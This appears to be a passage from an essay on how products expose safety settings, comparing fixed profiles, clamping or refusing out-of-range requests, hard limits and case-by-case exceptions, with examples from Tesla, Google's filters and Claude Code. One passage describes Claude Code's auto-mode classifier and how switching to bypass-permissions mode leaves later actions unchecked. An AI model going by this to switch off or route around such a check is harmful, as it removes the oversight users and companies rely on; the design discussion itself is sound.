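Offering only a few settings gives users less control. A driver writing for Electrek (2026) used to set the car to go 10 km/h over the limit. Tesla then replaced the number with profiles, and the driver found Sloth and Chill too slow and missed choosing a speed. Having few settings also makes testing easier, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tests them. A menu of five untested profiles may give users more confidence than a continuous scale without making them any safer.

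When a user requests a setting outside the tested range, a product can refuse the request or clamp it to the nearest tested value. Clamping has the same effect as the saturation that Nguyen and colleagues trained into their networks, but it doesn't depend on the training having worked. It errs towards caution only when the requested setting is looser than any tested one. If the delivery robot's owner requests a limit stricter than any tested one, the product should refuse, or at least display the value it will use and ask the owner to confirm.

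Refusal leaves the owner without deliveries until they accept a different limit or find another robot. Clamping at the loose end can also have a drawback. Traficom explains that drivers need some speed allowance because the car sometimes misreads the limit. If it reads 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 80 km/h, an allowance of 50% lets it reach 75 km/h, while one of 10% holds it to 55 km/h. The driver can press the accelerator, but a car that suddenly slows to 25 km/h below the limit may surprise the drivers behind it.

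A third option is a separate hard limit that applies at every setting. Google's fixed filters work this way, as do Claude Code's deny rules, which let a user or company forbid particular actions in every mode. The delivery robot could have a top speed enforced by a simple controller outside the network. Such a limit keeps working when the network fails at an unfamiliar setting, and the developer can test it separately from the dial. But it covers only the danger it was designed for, and a robot with a low top speed may be unable to get out of the way of a car.

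Hard limits cause the most trouble for people with unusual but legitimate needs. For example, Google's fixed filter for personal data could stop a bank's assistant from reading customers their own account numbers. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier is meant never to approve sending private code to an outside destination, so a programmer who has permission to share that code must run the command personally or leave auto mode. If they switch to bypassing permissions and forget to switch back, the classifier no longer checks anything else they do. This risk is realistic, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permissions bypassed.

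A maker can instead grant exceptions one at a time. Google restricts BLOCK_NONE to some cloud customers, and in Controllable Safety Alignment the provider reviews each company's written policy before using it. With reviews, the maker can give a looser setting to a studio that writes violent games without offering it to everyone, and can test that setting first. But reviews take time and staff, and a small developer or independent researcher may find it harder to get approval than a large company with the same need.
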